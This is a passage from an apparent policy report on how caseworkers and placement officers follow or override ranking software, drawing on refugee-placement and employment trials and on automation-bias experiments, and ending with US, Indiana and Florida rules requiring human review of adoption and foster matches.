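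The researchers also calculated predictions for the other caseworkers' clients but showed them to no one. In both groups, the caseworker's choice over the next 90 days matched the top prediction for 12% of clients and was one of the green options for 29%. These figures exclude Geneva, where caseworkers almost never opened the software. Caseworkers who were shown the predictions therefore matched them no more often than those who weren't, though without the comparison group, an agency might have thought the software guided the 12% of choices that matched its top prediction.

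Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of clients, and 21 of the 142 caseworkers with access never opened any. Use also declined during the study. But low use can't be the whole explanation. If opening a prediction had made caseworkers follow it for an extra 20% of those clients, the group's rate would have risen by about 7 percentage points (0.37 × 20), from 12% to 19%. It didn't rise at all, so caseworkers who opened a prediction mostly did what they would have done anyway.

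Caseworkers chose programs very different from those the software recommended, so Behncke and colleagues rule out the possibility that caseworkers already agreed with it. The researchers suggest that caseworkers were overconfident in their own judgment or did not want to help a tool that might later restrict their discretion. A similar system in Canada was never put into use, partly because frontline staff saw it as a threat to their jobs.

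The caseworkers may also have had goals for their clients that the software didn't measure. In a survey about their main goal for low-qualified clients, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers chose improving the client's personal situation, 35% chose long-run employment and 25% chose rapid employment. The software counted only the next 12 months, so a caseworker who thinks a language course will benefit a client in three years has a reason to ignore the score. The Swiss government could still object to this, since the law puts most weight on rapid employment.

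The trial can't show whether ignoring the software kept anyone from finding a job, because caseworkers with access to the predictions chose in line with them no more often than those without. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to follow the advice during a pilot. That would test whether the advice works, but not whether caseworkers would follow it without the money. The payments would also discourage caseworkers from acting on what they know about a client's motivation or personality, which is the main reason to give them discretion.

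### Services that left workers less choice

Other employment services have given the software more power. Under a system the United States introduced in 1994, state offices ranked new claimants of unemployment benefits by how likely they were to use up their entitlement. The offices then automatically referred claimants to services that help people find work, starting at the top of the list and stopping when the places ran out.

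Behncke and colleagues cite a Kentucky study that used random assignment and found that the system shortened benefit claims by 2.2 weeks. Another study, based on state records, found reductions of up to half a week. Both studies measured the effect of being referred, which doesn't show that the ranking picked the right people. A Michigan pilot came closer to testing the ranking by comparing targeted referrals with random ones among welfare recipients. Its evaluation suggested targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost.

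*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes a system, introduced in Poland in 2014, that sorted all unemployed people into three "assistance profiles" based on their calculated employability. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The rules made profiles difficult to change, and in many cases the profile kept people from getting particular kinds of help. Under such rules, a low rate of changes would be weak evidence of whether staff agreed with the results.

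Polish counselors could also influence a profile because they entered some of the answers that produced it. A counselor interviewed the client and then picked the closest answer that the software offered. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counselors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices from clients, to prevent abuse. The advice guarded against clients tailoring their answers, but a counselor who wanted a particular result could still choose between two plausible answers.

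A count of overrides would miss this kind of influence. An adoption caseworker could influence a ranking in the same way when she decides whether a boy who once played with matches counts as a "fire starter". If she changes that answer so that the family she prefers comes first, she will be recorded as having followed the list.

### Placement officers who followed random recommendations

Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons, or regions, and the choice of canton affects their chances of finding work. GeoMatch, a tool developed by researchers at the Immigration Policy Lab, recommends a canton for each case (a family or a single adult). *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an early version, conducted with the Swiss migration authority.

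GeoMatch first predicts what share of the next three years each adult would spend employed in each canton, based on age, gender, marital status, family size, nationality, native language and date of arrival. The government's register did not include education or work experience. The software then averages the predictions for each family's adults and looks for the placements that would produce the most employment overall, while still giving each canton its fixed share of refugees and of the main nationalities. Because cases arrive one at a time, it also simulates future arrivals to help save scarce places for the people who will need them most.

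From January 2020 to June 2023, a randomly chosen half of new cases got GeoMatch's recommendation. The other half got a canton drawn at random from those that the quotas allowed, which imitated the existing procedure. Both kinds of recommendation looked the same on the screen, and the officers didn't know which they were seeing. They could accept or override either kind.

Officers followed 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones. With about 1,000 cases in each group, they overrode roughly 35 GeoMatch recommendations and 27 random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of their written explanations mentioned family ties, rules on reuniting families or medical needs. Reasons like these would rule out a canton regardless of how the tool had chosen it.

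The officers followed 97% of the random recommendations, but this may not show automation bias, because they had little basis for choosing differently. The authority normally assigns refugees based on their records, without personal contact, and considers their preferences only in narrow legal exceptions. An officer who knows of no reason why a family should live in Bern instead of Zurich sees no harm in accepting either.

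The officers had also used much of their judgment before the software made any recommendation. They first screened out refugees who had to live in a particular canton, for example because of close relatives or a medical condition. The remaining refugees made up only about a third of the adults whom the authority placed through its fast-track asylum procedure. If the tool had made recommendations for everyone, officers would presumably have overridden it more often. An adoption agency that removes unsuitable families before it shows the list will also record fewer overrides than one that leaves them in.

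### Following good and bad predictions alike

Because officers followed nearly every recommendation, the trial could test whether the recommendations were effective. Adults whose cases got a random recommendation worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33. Three years after placement, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of cases in the random group and about 53% in the GeoMatch group. The researchers evaluated a tool they had built, but the blinding and the government employment records left them little room to influence the results.

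GeoMatch had no clear effect on employment for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but raised it by 3.9 percentage points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic changed the labor market so much that predictions based on earlier years stopped working. They had warned of this before they saw the results. However, they had not planned to compare the two periods, and the evidence for a difference is only moderately strong.

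Officers did not follow GeoMatch more often as its predictions improved. They followed 95.6% of its recommendations in 2022 and 2023, which implies about 98% in the two earlier years. During the pandemic, its predictions were of little use for choosing among the cantons it ranked highest for a refugee, but the officers could not have known this because the results took three years to arrive.

An adoption caseworker would have the same problem with a score that predicts how long a placement will last. She would get much faster feedback on a score that predicts whether a family will agree, because a bad list soon leads to repeated refusals.

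### Refugee agencies whose staff rearrange the matches

In the United States, private agencies choose a town for each refugee family from those where they have local partners. One of them, HIAS, has used software called Annie MOORE since 2018. Before that, its staff placed families one at a time, keeping track of which towns had room, the languages spoken there and the medical services available. Ahani, Andersson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* how the software matches all the families to towns at once. It estimates each refugee's chance of having a job 90 days after arrival in each town, then looks for the set of placements with the highest expected number of jobs.

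The best overall solution may look wrong for one family. Suppose towns X and Y each have room for one family, and each family has one adult looking for work:

| | Chance of a job in town X | Chance of a job in town Y |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Family B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The software would send family A to town Y and family B to town X, for an expected total of 1.0 jobs. A worker who looked only at family A might think this was a mistake and move the family to town X. Family B would then have to go to town Y, and the expected total would fall to 0.8.

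*Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (Ahani and Trapp, 2021) describes software that lets a worker drag a family to another town on the screen and see how the move would change both the family's chance of employment and the expected total employment across all families. If the town lacks something the family needs, the family's tile turns red. The worker can still lock the family into that town and have the software rearrange the others. For example, if nobody in the town speaks the family's language, she might still place them there because she knows that people there speak a similar one.

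The software also changed how staff spent their time. Karen Monken, HIAS's director for pre-arrival, said she spent 80% less time on routine matching and could concentrate on difficult cases, such as people with serious medical conditions. HIAS (2020) quoted her in a letter promoting the software to an innovation review committee at the OECD, and the figure is one manager's estimate. If it is roughly right, staff were no longer working out most routine placements themselves. That is sensible if the routine recommendations are good, but errors in those cases would get less attention.

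Ahani and colleagues calculate that the software would have raised employment by 22% to 38% among refugees whom HIAS placed in 2017. They base this on the software's own estimates of how people would have done in other towns. The gain in the Swiss trial was smaller, roughly 10%, but it was measured from jobs that people actually held and includes the effect of officers' overrides, which the HIAS calculation leaves out.

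Another American agency, Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, began using a version of GeoMatch in April 2023. Before that, its staff met every week to match families by hand. According to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Harnessing AI For Refugee Placement* (2023), the software let staff see in minutes, on a single screen, information that had taken them several inquiries to collect. This first version aimed to save time and spread families evenly among towns, and did not yet try to improve employment, so staff approval of it doesn't show that they trusted its predictions about jobs.

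### When an override takes a home from someone else

HIAS also used software to match refugees with people who would help house them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainians who wanted to enter the United States under a special program needed a sponsor there who promised financial, social and residential support. *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (Farajzadeh, Killea and colleagues, 2023) describes the software, called RUTH, which adapts a method for allocating social housing. By April 2023, RUTH had helped more than 40 families move, after an average wait of just over two weeks.

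RUTH keeps one main queue and a separate queue for each location. When a sponsor in New Jersey becomes available, the software first searches the New Jersey queue for a suitable family. If there is none, it offers the sponsor to the first suitable family in the main queue. That family can accept the sponsor or join the queue for its preferred location. Suitability depends on factors such as whether the sponsor has enough room and can cope with the family's medical needs.

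Soon after the launch, HIAS staff said they needed to override some of the matches and make their own. Farajzadeh and colleagues call the ability to do this critical, even though it weakened the method's guarantees. One guarantee is that a family will not get a place that a higher-priority family would have preferred. When a worker moves a family forward by hand, a family that has waited longer may have to wait again.

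Annie MOORE shows a worker the expected loss of jobs when she makes an exception. Making an exception in a queue means passing over a particular family, and the worker may have to explain why. Adoption has a similar problem when one caseworker's override takes a family that another child needed.

### Why some workers accepted and others ignored the software

Among the workers with measured rates, those at the Allegheny County hotline fall between the two Swiss groups:

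| Workers | How often they followed the software | What they had to do to depart from it | What they knew about the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss employment caseworkers | 12%, the same as without seeing it | Choose another program | Met the client about once a month |
| Allegheny hotline workers, for mandatory labels | About two thirds | Get a supervisor's approval | The new allegation and the family's records |
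| Swiss placement officers | About 97% | Override the recommended canton | Mainly the refugee's records |

Time pressure alone can't explain these differences, because people short of time do whatever takes the least work, which could mean either following the software or ignoring it. Some Swiss employment caseworkers had as many as 150 clients at a time. Meeting each client once a month would mean about seven meetings every working day, which leaves little time to look up predictions. But a refugee placement officer in an equal hurry would have saved time by accepting the canton the software recommended.

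The two Swiss trials better fit the explanation that having to justify an override discourages it. Placement officers had to write down their reasons, while employment caseworkers could choose another program without explaining why. Yet hotline workers often rejected the mandatory label, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Having to explain may discourage some overrides, but it isn't enough to make people follow the software 97% of the time.

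Trust is harder to judge. Employment caseworkers may have ignored the predictions they opened because they distrusted them or because of a difference in goals. The placement officers accepted random and optimized recommendations at the same rate, which could mean that they trusted the tool or that they had no view about which canton was best.

Two other differences probably matter more. Placement officers had to enter every case into the tool, and they could complete the task by accepting its answer. Employment caseworkers had to log in to a separate website for advice they could do without. Similarly, the matching platform at Florida's adoption agencies found families for a much larger share of children where caseworkers had to use it than where it was optional.

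The workers also differed in how much they knew beyond the software's data. An employment caseworker had usually talked to the client and formed a view of what would help, while a placement officer had little more than the records. Employment caseworkers might have resisted the recommendations much less if they had never met their clients. This explanation is a guess, because there were so few trials and the jobs differed in so many other ways.

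When an adoption caseworker starts a search, she knows the child well but knows most of the families only from their files. If her agency makes the ranked list the first screen she sees, she will probably call families near the top, much as the placement officers accepted the canton they were shown. If she has to log in to a separate website to see the list, she may start with a family she already knows and never open the list.

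## Designing the list and the workflow so that errors are caught

If caseworkers mostly call the families listed first, an agency should design the list on the assumption that it will contain mistakes. Several measures could help, but nearly all the evidence on them comes from other kinds of work, such as judging car prices and matching faces.

### Excluding families without hiding them

Pennsylvania's scoring rule never removes a family from the list, so in the example of the 13-year-old girl, a family that had asked for a boy could still appear on her list. With a firm exclusion, the agency picks a few disqualifying conditions, such as an expired home study or a child outside the family's age range, and the software drops any family that meets one. Caseworkers then don't waste calls on families who could not have been matched with the child.

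A mistaken entry does more harm under an exclusion than under the scoring rule. A false "fire starter" label only moves families down the list under the scoring rule, but an exclusion would remove every family that had marked fire-setting "unacceptable". Exclusions are also too strict for most questions on the form. The example family marked six characteristics "unacceptable", including having a parent with an intellectual disability. It also lacks approval for children with a history of abuse, so a rule that excluded families for every negative answer would take it off the girl's list, even though training might help it gain that approval.

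An agency can limit the harm from errors by excluding families only on confirmed facts, never because a field is blank, and by showing caseworkers how many families each condition removed. A caseworker who saw that an entry for fire-setting had removed 140 families, and who knew the child had only played with matches, would correct it. A warning is better than exclusion when training or a conversation might solve the problem. HIAS's refugee software, for example, turns a family's tile red but lets the worker go ahead.

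### Showing where a family falls short

A high total can hide a serious gap, so Slaugh and colleagues added subtotals to the Pennsylvania spreadsheet. The example family scores 100% for age, race and gender, but only 67% for special needs and 68% for health, schooling, behavior and history. The subtotals help social workers plan support for a family. Managers also found the spreadsheet useful with caseworkers who were waiting for a perfect family, because it showed that no family was likely to score 100%.

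An experiment on used-car prices suggests that subtotals can also make people worse at catching mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. When the overall verdict was wrong, people who saw it alone overrode it 41.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for those who also saw the separate verdicts.

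The difference came from cases where the two parts agreed, in which seeing the parts cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the parts disagreed, people did not use the warning, and overrides stayed at about 46%. Agreement should not have reassured anyone, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the parts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model. Subtotals on an adoption list have a similar weakness, because they all come from the same two forms. A family that ticks "acceptable" for everything will do well in every category.

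Participants who also read explanations of the advice followed correct advice more often (74.6% versus 69.9%) but were no better at catching wrong advice. Their accuracy improved only because they agreed more with a system that was usually right. The research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that explanations can also lead people to accept more wrong advice. It cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided.

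Experience may make people somewhat less likely to be misled by an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a tutoring experiment in which people who saw the AI's suggestions did worse on the questions it got wrong than people who saw none. When participants saw only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and other participants on about 76%. When they saw only its reasoning, tutors and other participants did not differ significantly.

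A caseworker needs explanations that she can check quickly. "Not approved for a history of abuse (home study, page 6)" takes her a minute to look up, whereas "strong match in all categories" gives her nothing to check. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. An agency could similarly put a family's gaps on the first screen and leave the reassuring subtotals for the committee's report.

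### Grouping families with nearly equal scores

If the example family changed its answer about lying from "will consider" to "acceptable", its score would rise by 1.2 percentage points. A difference that small is a poor reason to call one family before another, but on a crowded list it could separate first place from tenth. The software could instead show all families within, say, two percentage points of the top score as one group, and shuffle their order for each new search.

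*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring prototype that goes further and orders candidates by expected rank, the average place each would take given the uncertainty in the scores. Suppose families A and B score 90 and 88 on recent forms, while family C scores 91 on a form that is four years old. If C's true score is now equally likely to be 91 or 80, C belongs in either first or third place, and its expected rank is 2.0. A's is 1.5 and B's is 2.5, so A moves to the top of the list.

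The prototype also has a second table for candidates whose place in the ranking is especially uncertain, and recruiters can choose how many of them to see. Family C would belong there because its form may be out of date, which one phone call could settle. The researchers tested how much the ranking changed when they added noise to the scores, but that test doesn't show whether recruiters make better choices with it.

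Grouping gives the caseworker less guidance, and a family just below the cutoff may lose its chance over a fraction of a point. She will also probably start at the top of the group. Shuffling the group doesn't prevent this, but it stops the same family from benefiting every time.

### Choosing before seeing the order

Another way to reduce the influence of the order is to hide it at first. The software could show the caseworker about 20 eligible families in random order and ask her to pick three, then reveal the ranking and let her change her mind. Psychologists call designs like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for accountants, who would record a conclusion, their evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's output. The paper leaves open whether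 this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people cling to a wrong first answer.

The best-known early test was by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, while those in the "forcing" groups had to decide first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing groups. Forcing helped, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time compared with 27% in the forcing groups. Over all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy.

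Later results are mixed. In the legal judgment experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who judged a case before seeing wrong AI advice were more accurate than those who judged it afterward. This shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that people keep a good first judgment once they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts who had already made their own estimates still moved toward the AI's, whether or not that improved their answers. Their final estimates gave nearly equal weight to their own and the AI's, and the AI seemed to influence them more under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

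Showing the ranking only when it conflicts with the caseworker's choice might save time, but it can miss errors that the caseworker and the software share. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When its advice appeared only after a conflicting answer, people accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. But in another 1.9%, the person's first answer matched the AI's mistake, so no warning appeared. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In adoption, a caseworker who believed a false "fire starter" label would make the same mistake as the software, so she would get no warning either.

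Letting people decide when to see advice did not help either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people asked for advice on about a quarter of the pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically.

Forcing people to think before they accept a recommendation also has drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A caseworker responsible for dozens of children may soon start picking three families at random to get past the screen.

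Evidence from child protection also suggests caution about showing caseworkers the list only after they have chosen families. Risk scores seem to have helped more in the trial by Grimon and Mills, where teams saw them before their discussion, than in Douglas County, where teams saw them afterward. The two counties differed in other ways, but a caseworker who has already chosen three families may defend her choices if the list ranks other families higher.

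On this evidence, an agency shouldn't require caseworkers to write a shortlist before they see the software's ranking in every search. Asking for a shortlist in a random tenth of searches would add little work and would show how often caseworkers change their minds after they see the ranking.

### Recording reasons for following the list too

When a caseworker skips a family, the software could prompt them for a reason. A short menu would cover most cases: the family is unavailable, has declined, or lives too far away; an entry is wrong; or the caseworker knows something that isn't on the form. A free-text field could cover the rest.

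Caseworkers' reasons for following the software can be just as informative as their reasons for departing from it, though agencies usually think to ask only about departures. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the classification, some said the output showed something they had missed, and others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. If most caseworkers explained their choice of family by saying "it was at the top," the agency would know that few of them were checking the ranking.

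Requiring caseworkers to explain only their overrides also makes following the list the easier choice. The Swiss placement officers, who had to explain each override, rarely made one. An agency could avoid this by asking for a reason in one of every five searches, regardless of which family the caseworker calls first. The answers will still be imperfect, because few caseworkers will admit to reasons such as disliking a family's photograph.

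### Checking who is still available

Before adding a family to a list, the software could text them to ask whether they are still looking and whether their answers have changed. The message needn't mention a particular child.

Suppose 30% of the listed families are no longer available, each of the others has a 30% chance of proving suitable, and the caseworker has time to try five. If no one checks availability first, each attempt has a 21% chance of success (0.7 × 0.3), and she finds a family 69% of the time. If she tries only available families, she finds one 83% of the time. Few changes to the weights would probably help as much, although the gain depends on how outdated the pool is.

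The drawback is that families receive more messages, and some will not answer because they are busy. The software should mark these families as unconfirmed instead of dropping them. It could use a similar label for families withheld under Pennsylvania's 30-day rule.

### Reading the files nobody reaches

None of these measures will reliably find a good family ranked two-hundredth, so somebody also has to check the bottom of the list. Each month, staff could pick a few children at random and, for each child, some families that ranked too low for anyone to call. A reviewer would read the home studies and judge whether each family deserved a call. The sample should include some top-ranked families too, and the reviewer shouldn't know which are which, or she may look for reasons to agree with the software.

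If 5% of low-ranked families deserved a call, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 would include one 95% of the time. If an agency read 60 files and found no such family, it could be fairly confident that it was missing few good families. At an hour per file, the review would take 60 hours, which is a lot for a small agency but manageable for a state exchange.

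Pennsylvania could start by reviewing the files of families that appeared in no child's top five, which were most of the pool. But a file review can't show whether a family would say yes. Caseworkers would have to call some of the promising ones to find out, and those calls would also supply the missing data on families nobody tries.

### Measuring deference with a random swap

An agency can measure how much the order of the list affects which families caseworkers contact by randomizing the order where this should do little harm. When a caseworker opens a new list, the software checks whether the top two scores are within, say, one percentage point of each other. If they are, it randomly designates one of the two families, then randomly places that family first or second. The agency records whether the caseworker contacts the designated family within two weeks.

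Designating one family in advance means that each search counts once. A call to one family often rules out a call to the other, so it would be wrong to count both and treat the results as independent. Without a time limit, the results would show no effect for a caseworker who eventually called both families, even if she always called the first-listed one first.

Suppose caseworkers contact the designated family in 45% of searches when it is second and 60% when it is first. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of searches the agency needs in each group is approximately

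n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two contact rates. With 0.45 and 0.60, n is about 170, or 340 searches in all. Smaller effects need far more:

| Contact rate when second | Contact rate when first | Searches needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 340 |
| 45% | 55% | about 780 |
| 45% | 50% | about 3,100 |

The Florida agency that Dierks and colleagues studied registered about 340 children over several years, and not every search would have had a near-tie at the top. Siblings also usually share a search. The platform's logs covered 96 children in 58 cases, and at that ratio 340 searches would involve about 560 children. A single agency would therefore need many years, so several should run the same test and pool their results. Each should randomize its own searches so that differences between agencies don't distort the comparison.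 A statewide exchange could be faster: Pennsylvania's registered 239 children a year, and would reach 340 searches in about 17 months if every child had a separate search with a near-tie.

Even then, with 340 searches, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points either side of the estimate, so finding no difference would not prove that caseworkers ignore the order. The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues could rule out effects larger than about one point because it had 14,305 applicants on whom the two models disagreed.

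A large effect would not prove over-reliance either, because a caseworker who calls the first of two equally good families has done nothing wrong. To test whether caseworkers catch real problems, a reviewer could later read both home studies without knowing the order and note any serious problem the score had missed. If caseworkers called the families with problems much more often when those families were listed first, the order was making caseworkers read less carefully. Such problems may be rare, so this comparison would need an even larger pool.

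### Whether the test is fair to children and families

Lee and colleagues argue that deliberately showing officers a less favorable score for some applicants would be unethical. They avoided this by choosing at random between two equally defensible models. The same argument supports swapping families whose scores are nearly equal, because the agency has no good reason to think either order is better.

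The expected harm to children is small. If the two families' chances of success differ by 0.02, a wrong order adds 0.02 investigations on average. Putting the better family second in half of 340 searches would add about three or four investigations. But some nearly tied families will differ by more than 0.02. A coordinator who knows of a reason to prefer one family should be able to take that search out of the test before the software draws the order. The agency should also leave out urgent searches, such as one for a boy about to turn 18.

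The order matters more to an individual family, because a family that comes second could miss out on a child it would have adopted. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar consequence for applicants who happened to get the lower score. But when two families are nearly tied, one has to come second anyway, and choosing between them by coin toss is at least as fair as choosing by a fraction of a point.

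Consent is harder because the agency can't easily ask every child and family for permission to vary the order. It can explain at registration that it sometimes orders similar families at random. It should also tell caseworkers that a study is under way, but not which lists are part of it. Knowing this may make them more careful and reduce the effect being measured, but testing staff secretly could damage the trust that the tool depends on.

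An ethics board should review the plan first, as one did for the admissions experiment. The Colorado trial shows that randomized research in child welfare is possible, though Grimon and Mills considered testing the algorithm on its own legally and practically infeasible. A swap leaves every decision with the caseworker and the committee.

### What to log

The swap and the other checks work only if the agency saves each list exactly as the caseworker saw it, with every family's position and score, along with the answers and version of the weights used to calculate the scores. It can't reliably rebuild the list later, because families update their forms and staff correct children's records. Researchers in Allegheny County ran into this problem when they recalculated old risk scores.

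The log should also record when the caseworker opened the list, whether she used a filter or a map, which families she viewed, and whom she contacted and when. For each contact, it should record whether the family was unavailable, declined, failed the investigation or went on to a match. The Florida platform's logs did not record which families caseworkers viewed or called.

These records are sensitive because they include children's diagnoses and families' refusals. Researchers can work with copies that have the names removed, as Lee and colleagues did. The agency should also decide in advance whether supervisors may use the log to judge individual caseworkers. If so, caseworkers will have a reason to call the top family first and to choose the safest explanation from the menu, and the log will become less accurate.

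## Laws and agency rules that require a human decision

Most of the legal rules require a person to make the final decision, and a caseworker could often comply by calling the top-ranked family every time without checking anything. The rules rarely specify how an agency should design a ranked list.

### What the US government asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025), on 13 November 2025. It gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services 180 days to help states make more use of "predictive analytics and tools powered by artificial intelligence", partly to "improve caregiver and child matching". The order does not require anyone to review a match. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a family that a tool wrongly ranked last could not sue under it.

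The order puts pressure on states to show results by requiring the Secretary to publish a yearly scorecard on matching, placement disruptions and the time children spend in care. The listed measures do not include how often staff catch a tool's mistakes.

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for foster care, has promoted these tools since then. It brought together people from 20 states to discuss predictive models, and in February 2026 it launched a "technology incubator" to help states modernize their child welfare systems (ACF, 2026). Its issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), lists matching among the possible uses and cites randomized trials as evidence that predictive tools can improve child safety. But the trials in Colorado and Northampton County tested risk scores, so they provide little evidence that software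 will choose good families.

The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) deals with human review mainly in its grant terms. In August 2026 it awarded about $600,000 each to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation for three-year pilots starting on 30 September. Some pilots will help hotline workers sort calls, and others will work on foster placements or paperwork, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. ACF's head, Alex Adams, told StateScoop that all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making".

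ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires each agency to explain how it will monitor its model. The plan must cover how the agency will re-examine the weights and check its risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". An agency could provide these opportunities even if nobody ever used them. The wording also suits a risk score better than a ranked list, which usually has no threshold to override.

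A second program, ACF's *Technology-Enhanced Adoption Recruitment and Matching Innovation Hubs* (2026), deals directly with adoption. ACF planned to fund three regional hubs for five years, with up to $3.3 million each in the first year. Each hub must build matching tools and test them with at least two child welfare agencies. The tools must support professional judgment without replacing it. The hubs must also ensure human oversight, explain how the tools produce their results and have a clear process for handling errors.

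These terms are stricter, but they don't define oversight, and the suggested measures wouldn't show whether it was working. One measure is how often and how consistently staff use the tool, but use can rise while a tool's influence falls, as seemed to happen in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. Another is the number of potential families identified per child, which a tool could raise by listing families who are likely to refuse. ACF also suggests tracking how many matches lead to a placement and how many placements break down. This would reveal some bad recommendations, but not the good families that nobody called. The hubs may add their own measures, so they could still record overrides.

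The terms bind only agencies that take part in the two programs. Adams encouraged other states to start without waiting for a grant, because the federal government already pays half of some costs. Child Welfare Information Gateway, a federal information service, warns all agencies about over-reliance and reports that ACF wants to keep a "human in the loop".

### Indiana's promise to review matches

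Indiana plans to use its grant for an algorithm that matches children with foster families. It would look for patterns in successful placements and try to repeat them, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). The state's confidentiality policies currently limit its use of AI, but Harmony Gist, chief of staff at the Department of Child Services, expects that to change within the three years. She promised that staff would review matches and override any they considered unsuitable.

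The Indiana Department of Child Services' announcement, *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), mentions predictive risk models, staff training and quality checks, but not family matching or overrides. The promise therefore rests on what Gist told the press.

Even if staff keep the final decision, they won't find a better home that the software ranked too low by reviewing only the homes it suggests. If Indiana trains the algorithm only on past placements, the state will also face the selective labels problem described earlier.

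Indiana also plans to let foster parents see match results. If parents could see their own low rankings, some would notice mistakes that caseworkers would miss, such as an outdated answer about the ages they accept.

Gist also described current placement decisions as unstructured and intuitive, and said they needed improvement. She may well be right, but caseworkers could conclude that they are expected to catch the software's mistakes with the same judgment the software is meant to improve. They would need to know which reasons justify an override, and whether their supervisors would support them if a placement they chose went badly.

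In many cases, a caseworker may have no other home to choose. Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living outside their homes in October 2026, and the number of foster homes had fallen faster than the number of children since January 2025. In 2025, 228 children stayed in a department office for more than 23 hours. If a caseworker rejects the only open home, the child may have to sleep on a cot in an office. ACF (2026) wants every state to have more than one foster home per child by 2029. Reaching that goal would probably do more to make overrides possible than any rule about human judgment.

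### Florida's rules protect families who apply

Florida has more detailed rules, though they were written with human judgment in mind. The agency's team must rate each family on its ability to meet the child's needs and document the scale. A busy team could copy the match score into the file, but that would be hard to defend if the score, like Pennsylvania's, measured only how well two forms agree.

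The 2003 version of the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Evaluation of Applicants* required agencies to consider every criterion on a list when they approved applicants, and did not rank the criteria. A weighted score sets priorities in advance. Pennsylvania's original weights, for instance, made a child's age count 100 times as much as the child's wish for contact with siblings. Under a rule like Florida's, agencies could use a score as part of the assessment but not as a substitute for it.

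The strongest protection applies when a worker wants to turn a family down. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Adoption Applicant Review Committee* (2020) describes the procedure, though the state has since amended the underlying rule. The committee has at least five members, all with special training in adoption. None can have a personal or current professional relationship with the child or the family. At least one member is from the state department. If a subcontractor manages the case, its representative can't be the worker's direct supervisor.

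Committee members receive the home studies, background checks, court orders and any medical or psychological assessments at least seven business days before they meet. The family also gets at least seven business days' notice and may attend. Each member then recommends approval or denial and gives a written reason, or asks for more information. If the committee recommends denial, a regional director with no ties to the case makes the final decision, normally within 15 business days, and may consider new facts.

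The required documents don't include a match score or a ranked list, so members can judge the family without being influenced by its rank. But they may not find out that the worker's doubts began with a low score.

None of this helps a family that nobody called. The document covers only recommended denials and cases with "challenging issues", so a caseworker can comply with it fully while always starting at the top of the list and stopping at the first suitable family.

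### When a European court may treat the score as the decision

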